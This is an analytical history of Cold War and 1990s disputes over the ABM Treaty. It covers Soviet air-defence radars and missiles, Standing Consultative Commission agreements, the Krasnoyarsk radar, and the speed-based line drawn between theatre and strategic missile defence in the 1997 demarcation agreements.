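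Foster's guidance concerned tests, so it did not settle which capabilities were forbidden. If Article VI(a) covered even the slightest chance of stopping a strategic warhead, many ordinary air defences would have conflicted with it. In 1967 most American agencies had thought any high-performance SAM could play a limited part in defending its own site. Yet the Department of State told Nixon that the treaty did not restrict air defence as such.

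One solution was to read Article VI(a) as banning only a "meaningful" ABM capability. This reading fit the parties' clear intention to keep their SAMs, but the word "meaningful" does not appear in the article. The reading also required someone to judge how much protection would matter, and in what kind of war.

McNamara's figures from 1967 show that how much air defences matter depends on the war scenario assumed. Suppose a country's SAMs could stop 200 warheads. If the United States launched all 2,200 weapons that it had on alert, 2,000 would still get through, so the defence would hardly matter. If a Soviet first strike had left only 550, then 350 would get through. That is fewer than the 400 that McNamara associated with unacceptable damage, so the same defence would be important.

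Officials also had to decide which equipment to judge together. Article VI(a) referred to missiles, launchers and radars, but none of these can stop a warhead alone. If the Soviet Union connected SA-5 sites to Hen House radars, the missiles might be able to defend a wider area without any physical change. The treaty did not make clear whether this connection counted as giving the missiles a new capability.

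Other parts of the treaty raised similar problems. In 1988 the US Defense Department denied that a planned laser satellite, Zenith Star, would be a forbidden space-based substitute for an ABM interceptor. A department memorandum argued that the laser would have to engage targets one after another, which would be too slow in a demanding attack. The department's critics were measuring the laser against a different task. An interceptor missile destroys only one target, so a laser that could destroy a single missile might already be a substitute.

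Lin concluded that compliance decisions depended on "highly subjective judgments" about whether equipment could fully replace an ABM component and whether a target resembled a strategic missile. Each government made these judgements about its own programmes, using information its rival lacked. Under Article XIII, either could take an ambiguous case to the Standing Consultative Commission, but the other side supplied information there only "on a voluntary basis".

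## Did Soviet air defences cross the line, and how was the dispute handled?

In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence noticed a radar from the SA-5 air-defence system operating during ABM tests at Sary Shagan, a Soviet missile-defence test range in Kazakhstan. The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), and the activity soon stopped. In the 1980s, American officials complained that two newer air-defence systems, the SA-10 and SA-12, might be able to shoot down strategic missiles. They did not accuse the Soviet Union of testing either system against such missiles.

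The SA-5 complaint was about what Soviet crews had done, so the Soviet Union could answer it by stopping the activity. It could have removed all suspicion about the SA-10 and SA-12 only by giving them up, even though the treaty allowed air defences.

### How the commission worked

Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). The two sides met, with their advisers, every spring and autumn and could arrange extra meetings. The SCC discussed questions in private and could not rule that either side had broken the treaty. It settled a question only when both governments accepted the answer.

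The Standing Consultative Commission (1974) kept its proceedings confidential so that officials could speak freely about secret weapons. The American minutes of a June 1974 meeting at the Soviet mission in Geneva were classified secret, and the CIA released them only in 2003. When the U.S. Senate (1979) published a hearing with Robert Buchheim and Sidney Graybeal, the current and former American commissioners, it left out passages at the executive branch's request. The secrecy made compromise easier but made it hard for outsiders to check how a complaint had ended.

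Raising a complaint was a political decision. Groups of intelligence and policy officials first reviewed the evidence, and the president then decided whether to take the matter to the Soviet Union, according to *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute.

In an early case, the United States found about 150 new silos at Soviet missile fields in 1973. A companion agreement to the ABM Treaty banned new missile launchers, but the Soviet Union said the silos were launch control centres. It eventually laid out pieces of the new facilities where American satellites could photograph them, and the United States closed the matter in 1977. The Heritage Foundation was less satisfied, because the silos looked much like ordinary missile silos and might be converted with little warning. The photographs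 were good evidence of the silos' purpose at the time, but they could not rule out later conversion.

### The SA-5 radar at Sary Shagan

The SA-5 radar might have been gathering the data engineers would need to adapt it to track warheads, or it might only have been supporting operations at the test range. The American statement of 1972 exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation, so the United States could not be sure, even by its own criteria, that it had seen a forbidden test.

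The United States didn't have to prove its case in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), and the Soviet Union could stop the activity without admitting anything, which it did. A 1978 US government report treated the operations as neither clearly permitted nor clearly prohibited. It judged that an SA-5 with an ABM capability would require "much more testing, and testing significantly different in form", as well as visible changes to the rest of the system, which had not happened.

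The two governments had no shared definition of "tested in an ABM mode" until they agreed one on 1 November 1978. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the definition covered any interceptor that had attempted to intercept a strategic missile, or part of one, in flight, so a miss would count as well as a hit.

The definition for radars was more complicated. A radar counted if it tracked and guided an ABM interceptor. It also counted if it tracked a strategic missile, but only while working with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor.

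The table compares the American criteria of 1972, which the Soviet Union had never accepted, with the agreed definition.

| Event at a test range | American statement, 1972 | Agreed definition, 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence missile tries to intercept a strategic missile | Counts | Counts |
| Air-defence missile climbs far above the height of any aircraft, without a target | Counts | Does not count |
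| Air-defence radar guides an ABM interceptor | Counts | Counts |
| Air-defence radar tracks a test warhead during re-entry, with no ABM interceptor in flight | Counts, unless for range safety or instrumentation | Does not count |
| Air-defence missile flies in conjunction with a test of an ABM radar | Counts | Does not count |

To get Soviet consent, the United States accepted a definition that covered fewer events. But the two sides also made promises that applied even when an event did not meet the definition. They agreed not to test air-defence and ABM components at the same time at the same test range. They also agreed not to use air-defence radars to measure strategic missiles, which was one of the innocent explanations for the SA-5 radar's activity.

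### When was a radar only an instrument?

The 1978 agreement also tightened the exemption for instrumentation radars. The Americans had originally exempted radars according to their use. The new exemption covered only radars "constructed and used only as instrumentation equipment" (Buchheim, 1978, *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*). An SA-5 radar was built for air defence, so it could not qualify no matter how its crew used it.

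A government might still build a powerful radar, call it an instrument and place it where it could support a missile defence. The two sides therefore restricted where instrumentation radars could stand, reusing the treaty's limit of three million on a radar's potential:

| Instrumentation radar | Permitted location |
|---|---|
| Phased-array, potential above three million | ABM test ranges only |
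| Phased-array, three million or less, measures strategic missiles | ABM test ranges, or places to which strategic missiles are launched for testing |
| Phased-array, three million or less, does not measure strategic missiles | Anywhere |
| Not phased-array | Anywhere |

The rule made it less important to judge a large radar's purpose. If engineers raised an instrumentation radar's potential from 2.9 million to 3.1 million, the radar would be allowed only at an ABM test range, even if they still used it purely as an instrument. Below three million, the permitted location depended partly on what the radar measured, which would be harder to check from photographs.

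A missile might also cross the field of view of a radar being used for another purpose. Buchheim stated that this would not count as tracking. Without this exception, a country could break the rules just by switching on an ordinary radar at the wrong moment. But the other side then had to know whether the radar had tracked the missile or only detected it, so the parties agreed to take doubtful cases back to the SCC.

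His Soviet counterpart repeated the radar limits and the commitment to use the new agreement from that day (Ustinov, 1978, *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov*). After this, Soviet officials could no longer answer an American complaint by saying that only the United States had adopted the definition.

The United States later worried again about somewhat different uses of air-defence radars at Sary Shagan. In the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), the two sides agreed on a simpler rule. Neither would launch a strategic missile towards an ABM test range, or an ABM interceptor from it, while air-defence components at the range were operating.

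Under this rule, an outside observer had to establish only that a launch had taken place while air-defence equipment was operating, not what a radar was tracking or why. The rule would prohibit some harmless activity, but a country could avoid breaking it by switching off its air-defence radars before a launch.

The rule had one exception. If a hostile or unidentified aircraft appeared unexpectedly during a launch, crews could operate their air defences, but their government had to notify the other side within 30 days and describe what had happened. Any further information was voluntary. The exception depended on trust, since the other side might not be able to confirm that the aircraft had existed. However, frequent notifications would have looked suspicious.

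The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported that the agreement came out of a two-month session of the commission. American intelligence had first noticed the SA-5 radar about twelve years earlier.

### A "probable" violation that broke no agreed definition

In February 1990 President George H. W. Bush's administration reported that the Soviet Union "probably has violated" the ban on testing air-defence radars in an ABM mode. In the same report, it acknowledged "no known violations" of the 1978 definition of such testing.

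The two findings were compatible because they used different criteria. As the report acknowledged, the administration based its charge on the wider American statement of 1972. If a Soviet air-defence radar had taken measurements during an ABM test, this could count as a violation under that interpretation even if it fell outside the agreed definition.

The United States also wanted to stop activities that the 1985 understanding did not cover, since it applied only when a strategic missile or an ABM interceptor was in flight. In *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions for a 1988 treaty review printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, officials complained that the Soviet Union was operating ABM radars during launches of air-defence missiles, and operating ABM and air-defence radars together when no missile was in flight.

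Both commissioners had declared that their governments would use the agreed definition to implement the treaty. For activity after 1978, it is therefore a weak defence of the 1990 charge to say that the treaty's own words still bound both countries and might prohibit more than the definition covered. No agreed definition existed during the events of 1973 and 1974, so for those events the charge depended on a statement the Soviet Union had never accepted, and on ruling out the innocent uses that even this statement allowed.

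By 1990 the dispute had produced two agreements and a further concession: the Soviet Union said it was willing to take steps to end the remaining activities. These results were possible because the United States could name the activity it wanted to stop.

### What could the SA-10 and SA-12 do?

The SA-12 was a mobile system meant to protect Soviet forces against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. Western observers named the larger of its two versions, the SA-12b, Giant. The SA-10 defended important places in the Soviet Union against bombers and cruise missiles, and may also have had some ability against short-range ballistic missiles.

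The Soviet Union reportedly tested the SA-12b against the SS-12, a ballistic missile with a range of about 900 km. The treaty allowed defences against such missiles, so the tests did not show a violation. But they gave Soviet engineers experience with targets much harder to hit than aircraft.

The submarine-launched Poseidon was the slowest and shortest-range strategic missile that the United States still had. The SS-12 had less than a quarter of its range and about half its top speed. A missile with a range of about 1,000 km, such as the SS-12, travels at roughly 3 km per second, so Poseidon would have travelled at about 6 km per second. If a radar detected both missiles 120 km away and they flew straight towards it, the defence would have about 40 seconds to stop the SS-12 and 20 seconds to stop Poseidon's warhead.

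The SA-12 had reportedly intercepted a short-range ballistic missile only once in 20 tests. If so, it was far from reliable even against the easier targets. But early tests are better evidence of how well a new system works at the time than of how well it could work after further development.

Further progress became harder after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. The agreement banned flights of the SS-12, which had been the most useful target for the SA-12's designers, and later Soviet tests used targets with ranges of no more than 500 km.

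Under Foster's guidance, a comparable American test would have needed a review, because a missile with a range of 900 km climbs to about 225 km, far above the 40 km limit.

### Why testing could not settle the charge

In 1990 the Bush administration called the evidence on the newer systems "insufficient" but said they "may have some ABM capabilities". It also accepted that only a "meaningful" ability would break the treaty.

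The two governments had no agreed way to measure how well an untested missile might do against a strategic target. They could use the 1978 definition only to determine whether a missile had tried to intercept one. To estimate the SA-12's chances, engineers would have had to make assumptions about the warheads, the decoys, the number of interceptors fired and the radars that supplied data.

If 1,800 launchers were all able to fire once, and each shot had a 5% chance of stopping a warhead, they would stop 90 warheads on average. The 100 ABM interceptors that the treaty permitted could stop at most 100. A weak ability in each launcher might therefore matter in a large force, but officials had not agreed whether to judge one launcher, one site or the whole network.

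In 1988, American diplomats had instructions, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, to avoid technical discussions and debates about the precise meaning of the treaty's articles. They were to raise the SA-12 only as part of a wider concern that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide missile defence.

The instructions also rejected a Soviet proposal to classify radars by their observable characteristics. American officials thought this would give ambiguous results and that a radar had to be judged together with the systems around it. The objection was technically reasonable, but it meant the Soviet Union could not clear a radar by showing that its measurements fell below a set threshold.

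The political setting also made agreement harder. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes the SCC as particularly active under President Carter but heavily downplayed during Reagan's first term. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, complained in 1985 that it had failed to resolve any significant question and called it an "Orwellian memory-hole". He overstated the case, since the commission had agreed a definition and a further rule in 1978, but neither gave the United States a way to judge an air-defence system's ability without a test.

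### The case that the treaty was being broken

Some American conservatives thought the Soviet Union had already crossed the line. Senator Symms, an Idaho Republican, wrote to Reagan that Soviet officials had admitted using surface-to-air missiles and their radars as missile defences (Symms 1985). He asked Reagan to call simultaneous air-defence and ABM tests violations rather than "highly probable" violations, and to change the charge that the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide defence from a "potential" violation to a clear one.

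William T. Lee, a former American intelligence analyst, argued in his 1997 book *The ABM Treaty Charade* that Soviet designers had built the SA-5 and SA-10 for use against both aircraft and ballistic missiles. He drew on Russian accounts that had appeared after the Cold War. He also argued that large early-warning radars supplied these systems with target data, and that the Soviet Union therefore had the kind of nationwide defence that the treaty banned.

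If Lee was right, the missiles were meant for both air defence and missile defence from the start, so looking for a dramatic conversion would miss the violation. The additions that mattered would be warheads, computers and communications links. Satellites could not see most of these, and each would also have an ordinary use in air defence. The Soviet Union also had far more air-defence launchers than the 100 ABM launchers the treaty allowed.

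The critics could also point to Soviet behaviour under other limits. The Heritage Foundation argued in 1978 that the ambiguities in the 1972 agreements reflected Soviet interests, and that Moscow would exploit them. One example was the limit on "heavy" ballistic missiles. The United States had declared that it would treat as heavy any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one, which had a volume of about 69 cubic metres. The Soviet Union did not accept this definition and later deployed the SS-19, at about 100 cubic metres.

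The State Department concluded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement, because the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition. The critics thought such legal answers missed the military point, because the increase in capability that American negotiators had hoped to stop had happened anyway. They feared the same result if the United States judged Soviet air defences one test and one clause at a time.

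Their best evidence was a large phased-array radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American intelligence discovered in 1983. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the country's edge and face outward, but this one was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced across some 4,600 km of Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

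American officials replied that the radar pointed towards the horizon, as an early-warning radar must, and would have few opportunities to track satellites. In 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, admitted that the radar was, "to put it bluntly, a violation of the ABM Treaty". The critics had been right about the radar. The original Soviet explanation was false, so it was reasonable to give other Soviet assurances less weight after that.

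### The case against a secret nationwide defence

The Krasnoyarsk radar was good evidence that the Soviet Union would break a rule when it was convenient, but it did little to show that the country was building a working missile defence. The radar was still an unfinished shell when American visitors inspected it in 1987, and they found ordinary windows, outside power supplies and no protection against the effects of a nuclear explosion. Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, called it an early-warning radar in the wrong place. Putting it inland probably saved the Soviet Union the cost of building one or two radars in remote north-eastern Siberia.

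The Krasnoyarsk radar reportedly operated at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of a modern radar that guides ABM interceptors. Lower frequencies are useful for finding missiles at long range, but they give less accurate tracking data, and nuclear explosions can blind low-frequency radars more easily. Eight similar Soviet radars stood legally on the country's edge, where they would have had trouble giving precise data over the interior to the missiles that Lee considered dual-purpose.

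Supporters of the treaty also doubted that upgraded air-defence missiles could do much against modern strategic warheads. The SA-12's radars were too small and its interceptors too slow to protect more than a limited area. They thought giving the SA-12 a substantial ABM capability might be about as hard as building a new ABM system. To stop strategic warheads, it would have had to hit faster targets than any the Soviet Union had tested it against, possibly among decoys.

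American officials did not act as if they expected a nationwide Soviet defence soon. General Robert Herres, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 1988 that the Defense Department was not predicting a breakout. That year the organisation running America's missile-defence research estimated that the Soviet Union could not build a nationwide system with thousands of interceptors until after 2000, even if the treaty ended at once. The budget request for 1991 included $100 million for the main programme of decoys and other ways to get past Soviet defences, about 2% of the request for missile-defence research.

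The budget is some evidence against the more alarming claims. If the United States had believed that thousands of Soviet air-defence missiles were ready to stop its warheads, better decoys would have been one of the cheapest responses. The evidence is not conclusive, because American missiles could already overwhelm quite a capable defence.

The charge of a nationwide defence also had a legal difficulty. According to the American government's own account in Foreign Relations of the United States, a country could break the general ban on such a defence only by breaking at least one of the treaty's more specific rules. The United States could cite the Krasnoyarsk radar, but it had no proven violation by the SA-10 or SA-12. Several doubtful cases together justified closer attention, but they did not prove the suspicions about these missiles.

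The evidence available in 1990 better supports the conclusion that the two systems had no meaningful ABM capability. Lee's later evidence concerns what Soviet designers intended, but their intentions would not have solved the problems of speed, tracking and decoys. The critics had a stronger case when they said that the treaty could not rule out gradual improvement. The Soviet record also suggested that the government looked for gaps in the wording, even if it usually observed the clarifications it had accepted.

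### Patriot and the charge of a double standard

While the United States worried about the SA-12, it was upgrading its own Patriot air-defence system to stop short-range ballistic missiles. This made it hard for American officials to argue that such an upgrade was suspicious in itself.

The United States was also testing FLAGE, a small experimental interceptor, as part of its missile-defence research. On 21 May 1987 it destroyed a short-range Lance missile at an altitude of 12,000 feet (about 3.7 km). Under the instructions in Foreign Relations of the United States, diplomats were to defend the test by saying that the Lance did not fly like a strategic missile, and to add that FLAGE's place in the missile-defence programme did not imply any ABM capability.

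The Soviet Union could have given much the same answer about the SA-12 and SS-12. The comparison isn't exact, because the SS-12 flew faster and farther than the Lance, and the SA-12 was a complete system while FLAGE was an experiment. Even so, American officials would probably have been alarmed if the Soviet Union had tested an air-defence interceptor with money from its ABM programme.

The United States also used the 1978 definition to defend one of its own tests. Its Homing Overlay Experiment destroyed a mock ICBM warhead with an interceptor made partly from decommissioned weapons. American officials argued that this did not give an ordinary missile a forbidden ability. They said the missile counted as an ABM interceptor because it had been tested in an ABM mode, and the treaty allowed tests of ABM interceptors from fixed launchers at agreed test ranges.

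This argument was convenient for a one-off experiment. If the Soviet Union had made it about the SA-12, every missile of that type would have counted as an ABM interceptor, wherever it was deployed. The definition therefore gave engineers more freedom with experimental equipment than with a weapon already in service.

The clearest case of a disputed American upgrade involved early-warning radars. The United States was installing large phased-array radars to replace its old ones at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, both outside its own territory. It argued that both sites had existed in 1972, so it was modernising radars that the treaty already allowed.

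The United States treated the site as the baseline, rather than the equipment that had stood there in 1972. By that reasoning, a government could install a much more powerful radar and still call it the same permitted facility. In 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up the two sites, but Washington refused to link the issues. The United States had a reasonable argument for keeping early-warning radars where they already were, but the treaty did not say that their replacements could be of unlimited capability.

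Before he became Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft proposed that American officials judge their own missile-defence tests by asking, "Would we raise objections if we saw the Soviets conducting the same test?" To answer, officials would have to set aside what they privately knew about the test's purpose and look at it as a suspicious rival might.

Scowcroft's question would have been awkward for both sides of the American debate. Officials who defended FLAGE would have had to explain how the SA-12's tests differed. Those who wanted to excuse every Soviet test against a short-range missile would have had to accept similar American tests, including some for a programme openly intended for missile defence.

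But the same test could have different consequences in the two countries, because the Soviet Union already had a huge air-defence network at home and the United States had nothing comparable to upgrade. A successful SA-12 might spread missile defence across Soviet territory much faster than a successful Patriot could across America. Scowcroft's question can reveal a double standard, but officials would still need to judge the size and location of the force that might be upgraded.

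In a letter with senators Jesse Helms and James McClure, Symms accused his own government of a different double standard, saying that the United States was binding itself to the agreements while the Soviet Union broke them. The senators wanted Reagan to demand that Moscow reverse its violations, and the United States to respond in proportion if it did not.

### America rereads its own limit

The senators also objected to the traditional American reading of the ABM Treaty, which they thought had crippled Reagan's missile-defence programme. Article V banned developing and testing ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. For years American officials had applied this ban to lasers and other new technologies as well as to interceptor missiles.

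On 6 October 1985, Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, announced a broader reading of the ABM Treaty on television. According to FAS, this reading would allow the United States to develop and test, but not deploy, mobile and space-based missile defences that used new physical principles. Five days later, Reagan called the new reading fully justified but said that, as a matter of policy, the missile defence programme would keep to the old one.

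The argument was partly about the word "currently" in Article II's list of interceptors, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article V covered only those kinds of components, while a separate agreed statement dealt with future technologies. He also argued that the Soviet negotiators had never clearly accepted a wider ban.

The negotiating record favoured the traditional reading. In September 1971 Sidney Graybeal asked Viktor Karpov, his Soviet counterpart, whether the ban on mobile systems covered "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed. That December an American negotiator, Raymond Garthoff, suggested adding "currently" because new kinds of system might appear. Every American negotiator except Paul Nitze rejected the broad reading, and Nitze had supported the traditional one as late as May 1985.

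The United States was then accusing the Soviet Union of probable violations based on a strict American statement from 1972, while interpreting another part of the same treaty more loosely for itself. Symms supported both positions in one letter. Reagan's policy of restraint limited the practical effect of the looser interpretation, but he could have changed that policy without Soviet consent. In July 1993, the Clinton administration told Congress that the narrow interpretation was correct.

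## Could a speed limit separate permitted from forbidden missile defence?

In November 1993, four months after it restored the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty, the Clinton administration asked Russia to agree on a numerical line between theatre missile defence and ABM systems. The treaty left its main phrases undefined, and officials had argued about the SA-12 without any agreed way to measure it. Under the proposal, an interceptor would count as theatre missile defence unless it had demonstrated that it could stop a ballistic missile moving faster than 5 km per second.

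The proposal would protect Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), which the US Army was developing against missiles with ranges of up to 3,500 km. David Wright, who criticised the proposal in Physics and Society's *Symposium on Theater Ballistic Missiles* (1994), reported that THAAD would intercept these missiles at altitudes above 100 km and that the plans called for more than 1,300 interceptors. THAAD was mobile, and Article V banned mobile land-based ABM systems, so the United States could not even test THAAD if it counted as an ABM system.

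The talks lasted almost four years. They produced two agreements on where the line lay, but neither took effect.

### The bargaining over speed

Russia had inherited most of the Soviet Union's missiles and feared that advanced American theatre defences might stop some of them. In early 1994 it proposed a second limit, under which any interceptor faster than 3 km per second would count as an ABM interceptor, however slow its targets were.

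Limiting the speeds of both interceptors and targets made technical sense, because when the two meet head-on, they approach each other at the sum of their speeds. By Wright's figures, THAAD would fly at 2.6 km per second, so it would close on an ICBM warhead at about 9.6 km per second. An interceptor flying at 4.6 km per second would close just as fast on a target moving at 5 km per second. With that faster interceptor, engineers could practise at the closing speed of an ICBM interception while using only permitted targets.

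The United States rejected the Russian limit. The limit would have allowed THAAD but ruled out the Navy's planned wide-area defence, whose interceptors would fly at 4 to 4.8 km per second, and an Air Force plan to attack missiles from aircraft while the missiles' engines were still burning. In July 1994, the Americans offered a separate limit for each launch platform: 3 km per second for interceptors on land, 4.5 at sea and 5.5 in the air. These figures largely followed what the Army, Navy and Air Force already wanted to build, so they would have restrained little.

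In August Russia agreed to allow interceptors of up to 3 km per second on any platform. It was willing to let the United States test faster ones, but wanted further talks before anyone deployed them.

American politics then made compromise harder. Republicans won control of Congress that autumn, and in January 1995, 22 Republican senators complained that the added limits were turning the agreement into an "ABM/TMD treaty" (TMD stands for theatre missile defence). They called the original American proposal "clear and logical". According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration reportedly went back to limiting only the speed of targets.

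In May 1995, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on principles instead of numbers. Each country could deploy theatre defences that did not "pose a realistic threat" to the other's strategic nuclear force, but would not test the defences to give them that ability. Neither would deploy these defences against the other, and each would match the scale of its deployment to the theatre missiles it faced.

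The word "realistic" helped the United States because it excluded abilities that existed only in theory. Some arms control advocates thought it weakened the treaty. They read Article VI as barring a country from giving even one interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile. Under the new principle, officials could compare whole forces and conclude that a few successful interceptions would not matter. Whether a threat was realistic also depended on the country, since a defence that posed no realistic threat to Russia's large arsenal might be a serious threat to China, which had no part in the talks and, Wright believed, had fewer than 20 strategic missiles.

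By October 1996 negotiators had finished a text on slower interceptors, but Russia refused to sign it until the negotiators had also dealt with faster ones (Cerniello, 1997, *SCC Parties Clear Final Hurdle For ABM-TMD 'Demarcation' Accords*). Clinton and Yeltsin settled the outline of a second agreement at Helsinki in March 1997, and their governments signed both agreements on 26 September, together with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

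### Two classes of interceptor

The 1997 agreements kept Russia's figure of 3 km per second but used it instead to divide interceptors into two classes, with the same limits on test targets but different legal consequences.

| | Interceptors up to 3 km per second | Interceptors above 3 km per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest permitted test target | 5 km per second | 5 km per second |
| Longest permitted target range | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
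| If tests stay within these limits | The system complies with the treaty | Each country judges its own system |
| Space-based interceptors | Always counted in the faster class | Banned |
| American examples | THAAD, improved Patriot | Navy Theater Wide |

An interceptor that crossed the dividing line had to be re-evaluated. Suppose an interceptor flies at 2.8 km per second and each upgrade makes it 5% faster. After the first upgrade, it flies at 2.94 km per second and still complies automatically. After the second, it flies at about 3.09 km per second, so its owner has to judge whether it complies and may still approve it. The State Department's *Fact Sheet on First Agreed Statement* (1997) defined the slower class as interceptors whose demonstrated speeds "do not exceed, and have not exceeded" the line, so slowing a missile down again would not return it to that class.

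The negotiators had learned from earlier disputes about testing. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement Relating to the Treaty* (1997), a missile tested "even once" against a ballistic target counted as an interceptor in all its launches, so a government could not avoid the rules by calling it an air-defence weapon at other times.

The agreement also required all parties to measure speed relative to the Earth's surface. At the equator, the surface moves at about 0.46 km per second as the Earth turns. Without a common reference, two governments could have disagreed about the speed of the same missile by almost a tenth of the speed limit for target missiles.

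For faster interceptors, however, the agreement gave no test of what counted as an ABM capability. Officials had to return to the treaty's text and the 1978 definition of testing in an ABM mode. The parties promised to discuss concerns in the Standing Consultative Commission. The Clinton administration insisted that this did not give Russia a veto, but some Russian observers thought both countries had to accept a system before the United States could deploy it.

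The *Russia-United States Joint Statement Concerning the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997), issued by the two presidents at Helsinki, added softer assurances. Neither country had "plans" for interceptors faster than 5.5 km per second on land or in the air, or 4.5 km per second at sea, or to test theatre defences against missiles with several warheads or against strategic warheads. Russia had wanted bans, but the assurances were only statements of intention, which either government could revise each year.

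A further agreement required the parties to exchange information about THAAD, Navy Theater Wide and the SA-12, give notice of tests against ballistic targets, and report their interceptors' highest demonstrated speeds and their radars' potential. According to Cerniello, the SA-12 belonged to the slower class. The United States had worried for years about what the SA-12 might do, but was now ready to accept it based on its interceptors' speed and the targets used in its tests.

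### Why 5 km per second?

A ballistic missile needs more speed to travel farther. The least speed that will carry it a given distance belongs to what engineers call the minimum-energy path. For a range R on an Earth of radius E, where g is the acceleration due to gravity at the surface, the formula is:

v² = 2gE × s / (1 + s), where s = sin(R / 2E)

The formula comes from the shape of the missile's path. Once its engines stop, a missile follows part of an ellipse, with the Earth's centre at one focal point. A longer ellipse requires more energy, so the path that needs the least energy is the shortest ellipse joining the launch point to the target. The second focal point of that ellipse is midway along the straight line between the launch point and the target, and the ellipse's length is E(1 + s). Putting that length into the equation for orbital speed gives the formula above.

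For a range of 3,500 km and an Earth radius of 6,371 km, s is about 0.27 and s / (1 + s) is about 0.21. The value of 2gE is about 125 km² per second squared, so v² is about 26.7 and the speed is about 5.2 km per second. Other ranges give these speeds:

| Range | Minimum speed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 2.2 km per second | Short-range missile |
| 1,400 km | 3.5 km per second | Soviet SS-N-5 submarine missile |
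| 3,500 km | 5.2 km per second | Chinese CSS-2 |
| 5,500 km | 6.1 km per second | Shortest-range ICBM |
| 10,000 km | 7.2 km per second | Typical ICBM |

These are approximations, because a real missile's engines stop well above the ground and some way towards the target. They explain why the negotiators paired 5 km per second with 3,500 km. A missile fired very steeply could come down as fast as an ICBM warhead after travelling only a short horizontal distance, so the speed limit also covered tests that the range limit did not.

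Speed rises smoothly with range, so this curve has no natural break between theatre and strategic missiles, and any dividing line is a choice about which missiles to put on each side. With a line at 3.5 km per second, everything faster than the SS-N-5 would have counted as strategic, including many modern theatre missiles. A line at 6 km per second would have matched the usual definition of an ICBM but allowed tests against much faster targets.

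The American choice made sense given the missiles countries had in 1993. The CSS-2 reportedly reached about 5 km per second and modern strategic missiles at least 7, with little in between. But that gap came from decisions about which missiles to build and retire, so it could close. The Soviet SS-N-6, a submarine missile that both sides had regarded as strategic in 1972, had a range of 3,000 km, which implies a speed of about 4.9 km per second. Russia was still phasing it out in 1994, so the proposed limit would have classed a strategic missile as a theatre one.

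The gap could close from the other direction too. Public estimates of the range of the Taepodong-2, a planned North Korean missile, ran from 3,500 to 9,600 km. The lower figure would put it close to the line, and the higher one would make it an ICBM.

### Demonstrated and inherent capability

The American proposal depended on demonstrated capability, meaning what a system had done in tests. Russia was concerned about inherent capability, meaning what the system could do whether or not anyone had tried it. An interceptor that had stopped targets moving at 4.9 km per second would have no demonstrated capability against an ICBM warhead, but its inherent capability might be considerable.

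Lisbeth Gronlund, George Lewis, Theodore Postol and Wright opposed the proposal on technical grounds in *Highly capable theater missile defenses and the ABM Treaty* (1994). They argued that an interceptor's performance would decline gradually as targets became faster, rather than collapse just beyond the legal limit.

In Physics and Society, Wright described a calculation of the footprint, or defended area, of a system like THAAD. The calculation assumed a radar with a potential of 500,000, a sixth of the treaty's general limit for phased-array radars. With little help from other sensors, the footprint was somewhat smaller against a missile of 10,000 km range than against one of 3,000 km range, but both footprints were much larger than a big city. When early-warning radars directed the system's search, the footprint against the longer-range missile grew to about 700 km by 1,200 km.

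Payne, Blagovolin and colleagues (1994) defended the American proposal in *Proliferation, Potential TMD Roles, Demarcation and ABM Treaty Compatibility*, a study for the Pentagon's missile-defence agency. They objected that a footprint shows where an interceptor might get a chance to hit one warhead, not where it would protect people. The calculation left out decoys, equipment failures and attacks by many missiles at once. This is a strong objection to any claim that THAAD could have defended the United States against a full Russian attack, but it is less useful for separating permitted from forbidden defence, because most of these problems would also affect THAAD against theatre missiles.

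In Payne and colleagues' own example, a radar detects a theatre missile 1,000 km away, approaching at 5 km per second. The defence fires after 15 seconds, and an interceptor flying at 3 km per second meets the missile about 345 km from the site. The same radar detects an ICBM warhead, approaching at 7 km per second, only 400 km away, so the interceptor meets it about 90 km from the site.

Most of the difference comes from the assumption that the ICBM warhead is much harder for the radar to detect. If the radar had detected it at 1,000 km, the interceptor would have met it about 270 km away, so the warhead's extra speed explains less than a third of the lost distance. Because detection distance varies with the fourth root of radar reflection, a drop from 1,000 km to 400 km implies that the warhead reflects only about one-fortieth as much.

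Strategic warheads are small, so the assumption is reasonable for many comparisons. Wright's calculation gave both targets the same reflection, which would suit a theatre missile with a small, separate warhead. The disagreement therefore depended largely on radar and warhead design, but the proposed limit covered only speed. A country could have improved THAAD's radar, or supplied the system with data from other sensors, without exceeding the limit. Congress's auditors reported that THAAD could be used against strategic missiles but that they could not estimate how well (GAO, 1994).

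The best argument for judging systems by demonstrated capability was that the other side could check it. Satellites and other remote sensors could detect a test against a fast target, but they could not confirm the assumptions in another country's computer model. Payne and colleagues warned that if officials judged systems by simulation, the United States would limit its own systems based on its own calculations without being able to verify Russia's.

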